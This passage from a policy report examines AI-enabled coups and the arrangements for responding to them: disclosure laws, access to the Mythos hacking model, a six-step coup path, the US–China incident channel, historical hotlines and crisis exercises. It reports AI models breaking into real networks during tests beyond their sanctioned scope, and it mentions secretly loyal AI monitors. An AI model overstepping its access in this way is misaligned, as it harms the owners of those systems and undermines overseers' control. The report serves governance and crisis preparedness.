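- **California.** A law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a report when they make a new frontier model available to others. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.
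- **European Union.** The AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model's training passes a set amount of computing, or once the developer knows that it will. This could give early notice of a large model, but not of what the model can do. The Act applies mainly to models offered on the EU market and largely leaves out those a company uses only for its own internal processes.
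- **New York.** A law due to take effect in January 2027 will give large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

Congress has not passed a general disclosure requirement, and none of these laws clearly obliged Anthropic to tell foreign governments in February what Mythos could do to their software. The short reporting deadlines apply only to incidents, so they would not cover a company that had discovered a dangerous capability but caused no harm with it.

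Voluntary arrangements fill part of the gap. Britain's AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Build Fast with AI's *AI News Today July 3 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised the US government access to future frontier models before release, as part of the deal that ended the June ban. This gives the government earlier warning of a dangerous model, but if plotters controlled the government, they would receive that warning.

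### Who should decide which countries can defend themselves

Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos had clear benefits. Within two months the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and when Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, its customers everywhere can install the fix. An open release in April would have let attackers use the model before those fixes existed. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so defenders had little time. It also warned that people could not verify and fix flaws as fast as the model could find them.

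But a state also depends on software that no large vendor maintains. A ministry may have commissioned its own electoral roll or tax system, and it would need access to a model like Mythos to check the code in the same way. A private company was choosing who got that access, and no government or international body had agreed on the criteria. The company was not neutral between countries either, and its announcement describes the new capabilities as another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead in AI technology". Officials in Brazil or Indonesia, neither of which was among the 14 countries named in June, could reasonably worry about whether they would get access.

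Restricting the model was probably the right choice in April, but that leaves open who should have made it. Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over such work. That body would still have to deal with the American government, which showed in June that it could overrule the company on foreign access within hours.

### The argument that Mythos makes coups easier

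An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, applies Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups to these events. It appeared in May 2026, before the American order. Its main claim is that models like Mythos reduce the number of people needed to cause serious disruption at a chosen moment. The essay sets out a possible path to a coup:

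1. A small group gets early or privileged access to advanced hacking capabilities.
2. It uses them to find weaknesses in politically important infrastructure.
3. It times an attack to coincide with an election dispute, a succession or another crisis.
4. The disruption weakens coordination between institutions and public trust.
5. The group uses its existing contacts in politics, the civil service or the security forces to claim authority.
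6. Defenders struggle because some of them lack the tools or cannot see what is happening.

The essay argues that Mythos makes the first three steps more plausible. Glasswing helps by letting defenders fix flaws before similar models spread, and by building relationships that would be useful in an emergency. But it leaves a few companies in control of access, giving plotters a reason to pressure, recruit from or infiltrate them. The essay treats this control as a more immediate danger than an AI system seizing power on its own.

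A rough calculation supports the concern about early access. Suppose plotters must break into five separate networks, and each attempt on one succeeds 30 per cent of the time, as in AISI's first test.

| Attempts on each network | Chance of getting into a given network | Chance of getting into all five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 83% | 40% |
| 10 | 97% | 87% |

A group that had to attack without preparation would almost certainly fail, while one with weeks to prepare in secret could do well. The figures assume that attempts are independent and that failures go unnoticed. In practice, defenders would often notice failed attempts, so the true chances of success would be lower, especially for repeated attempts. Earlier disclosure would still help by giving plotters less time to prepare and defenders more reason to look for intruders.

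Plotters who can break into networks are still far from governing a country. The fifth step requires officials or officers to accept the plotters' authority, and Mythos does little to make that happen. The essay is also too quick to treat the hacking of military robots as a near-term threat, since Forethought's version of that scenario requires armed forces to have widely deployed fully autonomous systems. One reader who replied to the essay and claims experience as a hacker pointed out that skilled people can already break into important systems with ordinary tools, and that the break-in is rarely decisive.

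The same reader thought that keeping Mythos private was itself destabilising. A hacking model that nobody else has would be worth seizing, like the radio station in Naunihal Singh's account of coups, and the company becomes a more attractive target the longer the model stays exclusive. This is a good argument for putting a time limit on exclusive access, as security researchers do when they give a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. It supports immediate release less well, because that would have exposed everyone whose software still had no fix.

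*The coup that arrived early*, another LessWrong essay, goes further and overstates what happened by treating Forethought's scenarios as a description of the present. Anthropic had exclusive access to a powerful capability, which is one of Forethought's risk factors, but it announced the capability and helped others defend against it. Plotters would have kept it secret, and governments might then have learned of the model only from an employee, a spy or the first attack.

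According to the discussion under the May essay, such an attack might come first in countries with weak state institutions, armed forces that civilians do not firmly control, and digital services that depend on a few, possibly foreign, systems. Their governments are unlikely to have a relationship with a frontier AI company, so they would depend on another government to pass on a warning.

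## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China, where most frontier AI companies are based, agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Because the two countries are rivals, the agreement could matter more in an emergency than shared advice from five close allies.

### What the two governments agreed

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI risks in May 2024 and then stopped for two years. During President Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026, they agreed to resume the talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Just before President Xi Jinping's return visit in September, American negotiators proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*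 (2026).

The White House published the results on the night of 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's version followed the next day in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI together:

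| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | The countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American text covers more than systems that far exceed humans. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese ministry did not use it. Otherwise the two versions differ little.

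*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

Economic officials did much of the negotiating. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American push for the channel, and China's Commerce Ministry listed an arrangement for the dialogue among the results of the trade talks (Li 2026, *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US*). In an earlier round, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the US side (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). If economic officials also run the channel, they would have to pass any warning about a military AI system on to the military, and a trade dispute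 could interrupt the AI dialogue.

The US and Chinese militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". In a coup, the memorandum might be more useful than the AI channel, because it would connect the people who command troops.

### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments had still not announced a date for the November exchange (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

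Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua reported nothing about the channel, the dialogue or military AI. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement but gives no details.

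Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue in November. They may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange, or officials may have met privately. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The rule Bessent described would do little to stop a self-coup, because a president who orders armed robots to surround parliament meets the requirement that a human be involved in the decision. A stricter rule could require several officers to approve each operation, so that a coup would again need the cooperation of some of the people it has traditionally relied on.

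As of mid-November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or what either side had to do after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, pointed out that China had not publicly set out a clear agenda, which left the United States to propose most of it.

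### The Moscow–Washington hotline

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. At the height of that crisis, a letter from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took roughly half a day to reach President Kennedy. The two governments signed an agreement on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August.

The original Washington–Moscow hotline was a teleprinter link, not a telephone. Writing gave leaders time to think, and each side wrote in its own language, which reduced the risk of a bad translation. Operators tested the line every hour.

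The agreement provided for use "in time of emergency" but did not define an emergency or require anyone to send a message. Each government promised only to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader.

The Moscow–Washington hotline had its first major test in June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first message on the first day, and the two sides exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were flying to help the ship, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an attack on Egypt. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance.

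The hotline was much less useful when one side wanted to conceal something. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter sent a protest. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited them, but Soviet forces had just killed the Afghan president who had supposedly issued the invitation. Carter publicly called the explanation false.

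A second agreement, in 1971, added new duties. Each government must immediately tell the other about an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate one of its nuclear weapons, if the incident could create a risk of nuclear war. It must also report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create such a risk.

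These duties would be a good model for AI. "Unauthorised" covers a faction seizing control of a weapon as well as an accident, and a government that sees something alarming has to speak up even if it did not cause it. The American and Chinese governments could similarly promise to ask about strange behaviour by each other's AI systems before responding to it.

### The convention on nuclear accidents

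A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Experts drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in Vienna that summer. Governments adopted it on 26 September, and it entered into force a month later.

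The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a country to send a warning when an accident at a facility under its jurisdiction or control releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. The country must notify the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) "forthwith", giving the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then provide details such as the likely cause, the weather and the radiation measurements. Each member must name a contact point that others can reach at any hour.

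The convention also obliges the country to answer requests for more information promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable. But there is no penalty for keeping quiet, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

After the tsunami struck Japan's Fukushima power station in March 2011, the IAEA was in touch with Japanese officials within hours. Japan had good reason to report the accident, but the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, still asked for faster and more detailed information and flew to Tokyo to get it. The operators did not know what was happening inside the damaged reactors. Developers may have the same difficulty in the first hours after losing control of an AI system.

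In autumn 2017, Europeans learned of a release of radioactive ruthenium only because their own monitoring stations across the continent detected it. No country reported an accident. Scientists traced the ruthenium to the southern Urals, most likely to the Mayak nuclear plant, but Russia denied that the plant was responsible. The amounts that reached other countries were harmless, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report the release.

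Outsiders have no equivalent instruments for AI, although a model that copies itself to foreign servers may leave traces there. A convention for AI would therefore rely even more on the honesty of the country responsible.

### The Paris Call

The US–China channel also leaves out everyone else. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

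The Call contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Its most promising feature is that companies signed it. They usually learn of an incident first. An alert from a company could reach France or Canada even if the American government preferred to wait. But a government that can order a company to switch off its models for foreigners could probably also order it to keep an incident secret.

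The United States is unlikely to join anything stricter soon. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules for AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

| Arrangement | What starts a message | Who is expected to send it |
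|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Any emergency | Either leader, with no duty to do so |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | A possible unauthorised or accidental detonation, or an unexplained warning signal | The weapon's owner, or the country that detects the signal |
| Early notification convention, 1986 | A radioactive release that may cross a border | The country responsible for the facility |
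| US–China channel, 2026 | A "serious incident", undefined in public | The government whose model is involved |
| Paris Call, 2026 | A serious incident, with no common threshold | The countries and companies that signed |

### Why plotters would not report themselves

All these arrangements work best when the sender wants to warn others. Bessent described the US–China channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models, so it is well suited to accidents.

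Several accidents in 2026 were of this kind. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but the tests were mistakenly left connected to the internet. A quick warning can help the victim understand such a break-in and end it. The US–China channel would not have helped Australia, which is not part of it.

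A government's choice between reporting and hiding depends on what each would cost. Let R be the cost of reporting an incident, D the cost if others discover that the government hid it, and p the chance that they do. Reporting is better when

p × D > R

For an accident, R might be 10 units of embarrassment and D 50 units of lost trust and retaliation. The government should then report if p, the chance of discovery, is above 20 per cent. Better outside monitoring would raise p and make honest reports more likely.

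If plotters reported their coup, it would fail. If they stayed silent and were discovered, they would lose at most as much, and less once they had consolidated power. Reporting therefore never leaves them better off, however good the monitoring is.

The lawful government may want to send a warning but not know there is anything to report. The officials responsible for alerts may even be using a secretly loyal AI system to monitor for incidents. A state outgrowing all others through ordinary investment may have no incident to report.

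Plotters could also use the channel to deceive other governments. They could describe a cyberattack on the opposition's foreign servers as a testing accident, or say that the president had fallen ill and a deputy was in charge. With AI they could imitate the president's voice and writing style. A lie told this way might be more convincing over an official line than on television.

A duty to answer questions would help with this problem because outsiders could start the exchange themselves. Requiring more reports would help less and would not solve it. The 1986 convention contains a duty to answer questions, but it applies only after an accident. An AI agreement could extend it to reasonable suspicions and specify what a satisfactory answer should include, such as a call with named officials or a visit by inspectors.

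### Testing a suspicion

Suppose a government receives intelligence suggesting that a rival is close to dominance, and the intelligence has a 30 per cent chance of being right. The government asks the rival for an explanation that it can check within a day. An innocent rival provides one 90 per cent of the time, and a guilty one 40 per cent of the time.

| Response | Chance that the alarm is right |
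|---|---|
| Convincing explanation | 16% |
| No convincing explanation | 72% |

Neither response is conclusive, but either one, combined with other evidence, could show whether to prepare sanctions or relax. Asking is also far less risky than committing sabotage that might turn out to be a mistake.

The calculation depends on innocent governments usually answering. China has often not answered in a crisis. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach senior officials. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If an innocent government gives a convincing explanation only half the time, the lack of one is very weak evidence, raising the chance that the alarm is right from 30 to just 34 per cent.

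If the United States and China talked often in quiet times, each could learn more from the other's silence. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a "habit of talking". Officials could start with minor incidents and regular tests of the line, as the hotline's operators did. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests first sharing technical information that reveals no sensitive details.

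### Reassuring a rival and preventing a mistaken attack

A domestic crisis in a nuclear-armed country can frighten its rivals. On 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng. Milley later told the Senate that he had wanted to calm the situation after intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. Critics accused him of going behind the president's back. He replied that he had coordinated the call with the defence secretary's staff.

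During an AI-enabled coup, the lawful government could likewise tell its rivals which forces it no longer controlled and ask them not to treat unusual movements as preparation for war. Outsiders could promise not to exploit the crisis, as the United States promised during Prigozhin's rebellion. Such messages could keep a foreign war from starting during the coup, though they would not remove the plotters.

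The channel could also prevent retaliation for something that nobody ordered. If an American model under test broke into the control system of a Chinese power grid, it would look like an attack to Chinese engineers. The American government could send the network addresses the model was operating from, a record of what it had done and instructions for blocking it. China could check the addresses and the record against its own logs, so it would not have to rely on American good faith alone.

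A warning has to reach the people who might react to it. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket, but the notice did not reach Russia's radar crews, who reported a possible missile attack. The alert went as far as President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. An AI warning that stopped at the Treasury or the Commerce Ministry could fail in the same way.

### Reaching officials who have not joined the coup

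In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and cut his telephone lines. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, so they largely controlled the official lines to Moscow. President George H. W. Bush could not get through to Gorbachev. On 20 August he instead reached Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who was leading the resistance from its parliament building. The coup collapsed the next day.

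One telephone line still worked, so Bush could learn from Yeltsin what was happening and offer support to the lawful side. Plotters could easily capture a channel with a single terminal. Separate contacts between armed forces, cyber security agencies, AI security institutes and companies would be harder to control, and wider crisis plans could include other back-channels. Conflicting accounts from these contacts would be a sign that something was wrong.

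Unofficial talks can build some of these relationships. Brookings (2026) attributes the survival of its long-running AI dialogue with Tsinghua University to shared interest rather than trust. A scholar cannot speak for a government, but might know which official to call and whether the person who answers is really that official. The participants could agree in advance on questions that an impersonator would struggle to answer.

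The United States and China could not be fully open about arranging alternative contacts. Each would see a list of them as an invitation for the other to meddle in its politics, especially if the list included opposition politicians. Contacts between armed forces or technical agencies would be easier to justify, because both governments need them to handle accidents anyway.

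## Plans drafted in advance, and the exercises that test them

A hotline helps only if the officials who answer it know what they may do next. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 by the British think tank Chatham House, proposes ways to settle much of this before an AI crisis begins. Wilkinson and colleagues think binding global rules on AI are close to impossible for now. The United States sees no reason to constrain companies it can regulate by itself, China will not let outsiders inspect its models, and many other countries worry more about losing access to the technology. A disaster could weaken this resistance for a while, and governments that had drafts, experts and contacts ready could then act before attention moved elsewhere.

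The proposals mainly concern accidents, misuse and economic shocks. Wilkinson and colleagues mention AI-enabled coups once, describing mass propaganda, faked videos of leaders and cyberattacks that together topple a government. That description would not cover a president who used the state's own AI systems to overturn an election result. Wilkinson and colleagues also hope to use a crisis to create lasting rules afterward, but if a coup succeeded in a leading AI country, the plotters would help write them.

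### What governments would prepare

The first proposal is a set of "off-the-shelf" agreements. Governments would settle the core of each text in advance: what it covers, what members must do and how others check compliance. The rest would come in modules that negotiators could choose to suit the crisis. Countries could help draft the agreements without promising to sign them, and could leave enforcement, costs and limits on sovereignty for later. Postponing these questions makes it easier to start, but governments would argue about them longest in an emergency.

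Some preparations don't require a treaty. The Financial Stability Board could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and the UN's office for digital technologies could write a protocol for cross-border incidents.

With red lines agreed in advance, everyone would know when to use these tools. For example, using AI to design a biological weapon would trigger a protocol for reporting the threat. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes closed sessions in which experts looked for red lines that governments could measure and enforce.

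AI security institutes would get a formal role in crises, because they already test models together and have agreements with developers. But they are small for the job. Britain gave its institute £100 million for its first two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than major private labs spend in a week. The institutes would also host rapid-response teams of experts from allied countries, who would diagnose a problem and help contain it, as WHO teams do in outbreaks. These teams could start within groups that already share intelligence, such as the Five Eyes.

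Finally, governments would investigate together and announce jointly who or what had caused the crisis. Such announcements have been slow. Britain, the United States and several allies took seven months to publicly blame North Korea for the WannaCry cyberattack, and 75 days to blame Russia for disabling Viasat satellite modems at the start of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. During a coup, a joint statement within a day that a recording of the president was probably fake would be more useful than a definite answer two months later.

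### Three crises and the powers behind the responses

Wilkinson and colleagues base their advice on the financial crisis of 2007–08, WannaCry and COVID-19. They consider the response to the financial crisis the best model because central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed and had the authority to act.

During the financial crisis of 2007–08, institutions responded faster when they already had the legal power to act. On 9 August 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three investment funds, and the European Central Bank lent other banks about €95 billion the same day. Lending to banks was its normal business, so it needed nobody's permission. On 16 September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the US Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion. It relied on a clause from 1932 that allowed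 emergency loans outside the banking system in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The Treasury's plan to rescue the banks took longer because it needed a new law, and the House of Representatives rejected the first version.

| Measure | Power behind it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank lends banks €95 billion | Ordinary lending powers | Same day |
| Federal Reserve lends to AIG | Emergency clause from 1932 | 1 day after Lehman's failure |
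| Federal Reserve offers foreign central banks another $180 billion | Existing power to deal in foreign currencies | 3 days after |
| US government creates a $700 billion rescue fund | New law | 18 days after |
| G20 leaders create the Financial Stability Board | New political agreement | Over 6 months after |

The World Health Organization (WHO) also had standing powers, though of a different kind. The International Health Regulations oblige governments to report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO can also ask a government to confirm reports from other sources. On 31 December 2019, its staff in China found a public notice about pneumonia cases in Wuhan. They asked the Chinese authorities for information the next day and received some on 3 January. The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether the outbreak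 was an international emergency. It met again on 30 January, and the director-general declared one.

China could not have vetoed that declaration, and this feature would be worth copying in plans for coups. But the declaration allowed the WHO only to make recommendations, and governments closed borders, competed for vaccines and blamed one another largely as they chose. Wilkinson and colleagues present COVID-19 as a case of missing institutions, but it also shows that an existing institution can have an agreed trigger that leads to very little action.

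WannaCry spread on 12 May 2017. It encrypted the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment to unlock them. It hit about a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals. Other trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice came too late. That evening a security researcher working on his own noticed that the program tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address, which ended the spread because the program stopped whenever the address answered.

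Wilkinson and colleagues credit informal contacts between companies and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre with speeding up the response to WannaCry. They conclude that responses to narrow, technical crises are the easiest to coordinate. Their claim that WannaCry helped to clarify what states may not do in cyberspace is weaker, because, as they note, governments had already drawn up the relevant UN norms by 2015, and because six weeks after WannaCry, Russian military hackers exploited the same flaw in Windows for NotPetya, an even more expensive attack.

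### How much time a draft saves

Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016 as evidence that drafts speed up agreement. The amendment extended the Montreal Protocol, a treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, to hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced those chemicals and do little harm to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. According to the paper, a complete American-led draft was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it, so they could move relatively quickly once they were.

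Early drafts did not lead to a quick agreement, however. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed an amendment on HFCs in the spring of 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico proposed their own later that year. Governments adopted an amendment seven years later, and it entered into force in January 2019. They also had to negotiate much of the final bargain, including a freeze on HFC use that starts in 2024 for most developing countries and in 2028 for a group that includes India and several Gulf states. The years of drafts and informal talks could not make governments want an agreement, but they probably helped at the end, since governments adopted the amendment less than a year after deciding in November 2015 to negotiate in earnest.

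The convention on reporting nuclear accidents is a better example. In January 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on what countries should tell one another after a release of radiation. When Chernobyl made governments want a treaty, their experts could build on those guidelines, and governments adopted the convention five months after the explosion.

Five months is still far too long to take to respond to a coup. Suppose the response window is 14 days and governments need 2 days to detect the power grab, 5 to agree on what has happened, 10 to decide what to do and 2 to act, or 19 in all. If a finished draft cuts the deciding to 2 days, the total falls to 11. But if they then spend 9 days instead of 5 arguing over whether it was a coup, the total rises to 15 and they are late again. An agreement for this purpose would have to be in force beforehand and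 include a way to settle whether a coup has happened.

### Why a power grab needs a different plan

Wilkinson and colleagues list conditions that make a crisis likely to produce cooperation. A coup in a leading AI country would meet few of them.

| Condition | Financial crisis | COVID-19 | Coup in a leading AI country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can see what is wrong | Banks were failing | Governments disputed the virus's origin | The new rulers claim to be lawful |
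| All major powers suffer alike | Largely | All suffered, but blamed one another | Some governments may gain |
| People trust the relevant experts | Mostly | Many did not | Experts on AI cannot decide who is president |
| A body with authority exists | Central banks | The WHO, without enforcement powers | None |

AI security institutes could check whether a video is genuine or examine the logs of a government system, but it is for courts, electoral commissions and observers to judge whether an election result stands. A response team for a coup would therefore need constitutional lawyers and election monitors as well as engineers, and the engineers should report only what the machines did.

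The trigger should combine political acts with technical signs. The African rules against coups show that governments can define political acts in advance, and foreigners can often see these acts from public sources. The technical signs would help to distinguish an AI-enabled coup from an ordinary constitutional dispute. A graduated trigger might work like this:

| What outsiders learn | What they do |
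|---|---|
| A technical sign alone, such as a change that lets one person command all the army's drones | Ask for an explanation that they can check within a day |
| A political act alone, such as staying in office after the term ends or preventing parliament from meeting | Refuse to recognise the usurper and send observers |
| Both | Also suspend AI services and chip deliveries and freeze the state's foreign accounts, for 14 days unless members renew the measures |

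Plans would need a separate trigger for a state that outgrows all others through investment, based on the early signs Sytsma advises governments to watch. The first response should be talks rather than penalties.

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include the United States and Russia, already has rules for acting against a member without its consent. In 1991, weeks after the failed Soviet coup, the members of what is now the OSCE promised to support the lawful institutions of any member whose elected government came under attack. In January 1992 they agreed that they could respond to gross violations of their commitments without the consent of the country concerned, and that July they suspended Yugoslavia. Ten members together can also send experts to investigate a serious threat to democracy in another, even if it refuses. Members did this over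 Belarus in September 2020 and published a report seven weeks later. The OSCE has no army and cannot impose sanctions, and seven weeks would be too slow, but its rules would let other governments start an investigation into a disputed transfer of power in Washington. The rules don't cover China, which is not a member.

Under European Union rules, a member accused of a serious breach of EU values does not vote on its own case, but all the others have to agree before it can lose any rights, so a single ally can block the penalty. Poland and Hungary, both under scrutiny, promised for years to protect each other. A plan against coups should therefore exclude the country concerned from the vote and let a large majority of the rest decide.

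Voting rules do not help if the missing member also supplies the coalition's intelligence and computers. Engineers design power grids to an "N-1" standard, under which the grid must keep running after any one part fails. Governments could examine a coalition the same way, by asking which tasks nobody else could do if a given member were gone, and repeating this for every member. A rapid-response team built on the Five Eyes would do badly without the United States, and plotters who controlled the American agencies might also be reading the team's reports.

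BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports on a meeting in Canada where participants wanted middle powers to set up an authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China. One participant doubted that anything would happen if Canada's prime minister alone asked for a pause in AI development. A group of countries would have more influence. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that middle powers control important points in the supply chain, can host talks on neutral ground and often hold the deciding votes in international bodies.

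### What officials did in exercises

Exercises can show in advance how officials might behave in a crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three that RAND's European branch ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each one, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members who learned that criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model the cabinet had funded and promoted, for cyberattacks on a huge scale. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards for anyone to download, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer could no longer solve the problem.

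Shamir and colleagues count six issues that dominated the discussions, although their summary lists seven:

- when a wave of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis;
- how to act against a company that the government has publicly backed;
- how to manage a model's risks without an independent way to measure them;
- how to prevent misuse of a model that anyone can download;
- how to protect critical infrastructure;
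- how to use the crisis to improve institutions;
- whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries.

Without an agreed threshold, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Talks with other countries were too slow to help during the simulated crisis. The officials also found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than general warnings or silence. The exercise is the most direct evidence that governments need to set a threshold in advance. It doesn't show how much time a threshold would save, because no group had one. Organisers could find out by giving one to half the groups next time.

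The officials were reluctant to act against FlowGPT's developer because admitting that the company was a danger meant admitting that the government had made a mistake and giving up a valuable national asset. In a power grab, a government that ran its ministries on one company's AI would find it even harder to act against that company.

RAND has also run hundreds of simulations in the United States, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Participants usually play the president's senior security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises with 119 participants on the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. Machines or accidents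 caused these crises, so nobody had to decide whether a foreign government was still lawful.

Another scenario in the series, Two Moonshots, is closer to a race for dominance. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that participants who believed the first country to develop AGI would gain a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have cut short the normal American decision process. Real officials would also be tempted to cut the process short when a rival seemed close to a breakthrough.

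On 26 March 2025, the Canadian government's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, brought about 30 security officials, researchers and industry representatives together in Ottawa to discuss five AI scenarios. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes one called "Hyperpower", in which a single actor controls the only superintelligence by 2030 and could establish a global tyranny. Participants worked in groups on what each scenario would mean and what governments should do about it. The resulting recommendations included checks to stop a chief executive, a national leader or a single country from taking control of advanced AI for their own ends. Another recommendation was that, if the leading powers refused to cooperate, other governments should prepare agreements that those powers could join later.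 Participants did not have to choose a measure against a deadline.

The exercises that came closest to simulating a self-coup were about American elections, not AI. In June 2020 the Transition Integrity Project had more than 100 people, many of them former American officials, act out four versions of that year's presidential election and its aftermath. In January 2023 the Vet Voice Foundation, a veterans' group, gave a team of former officials six hours to handle a disputed election in which part of the military sided with the rebels. Both exercises focused on what Americans would do. An exercise on an AI-enabled coup should also include foreign ministers, cloud companies and chip suppliers.

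An exercise also needs realistic plotters. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a cyber exercise in which members of Congress faced an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 past operations. A similar agent could play the plotters and try far more strategies than a few volunteers could in an afternoon.

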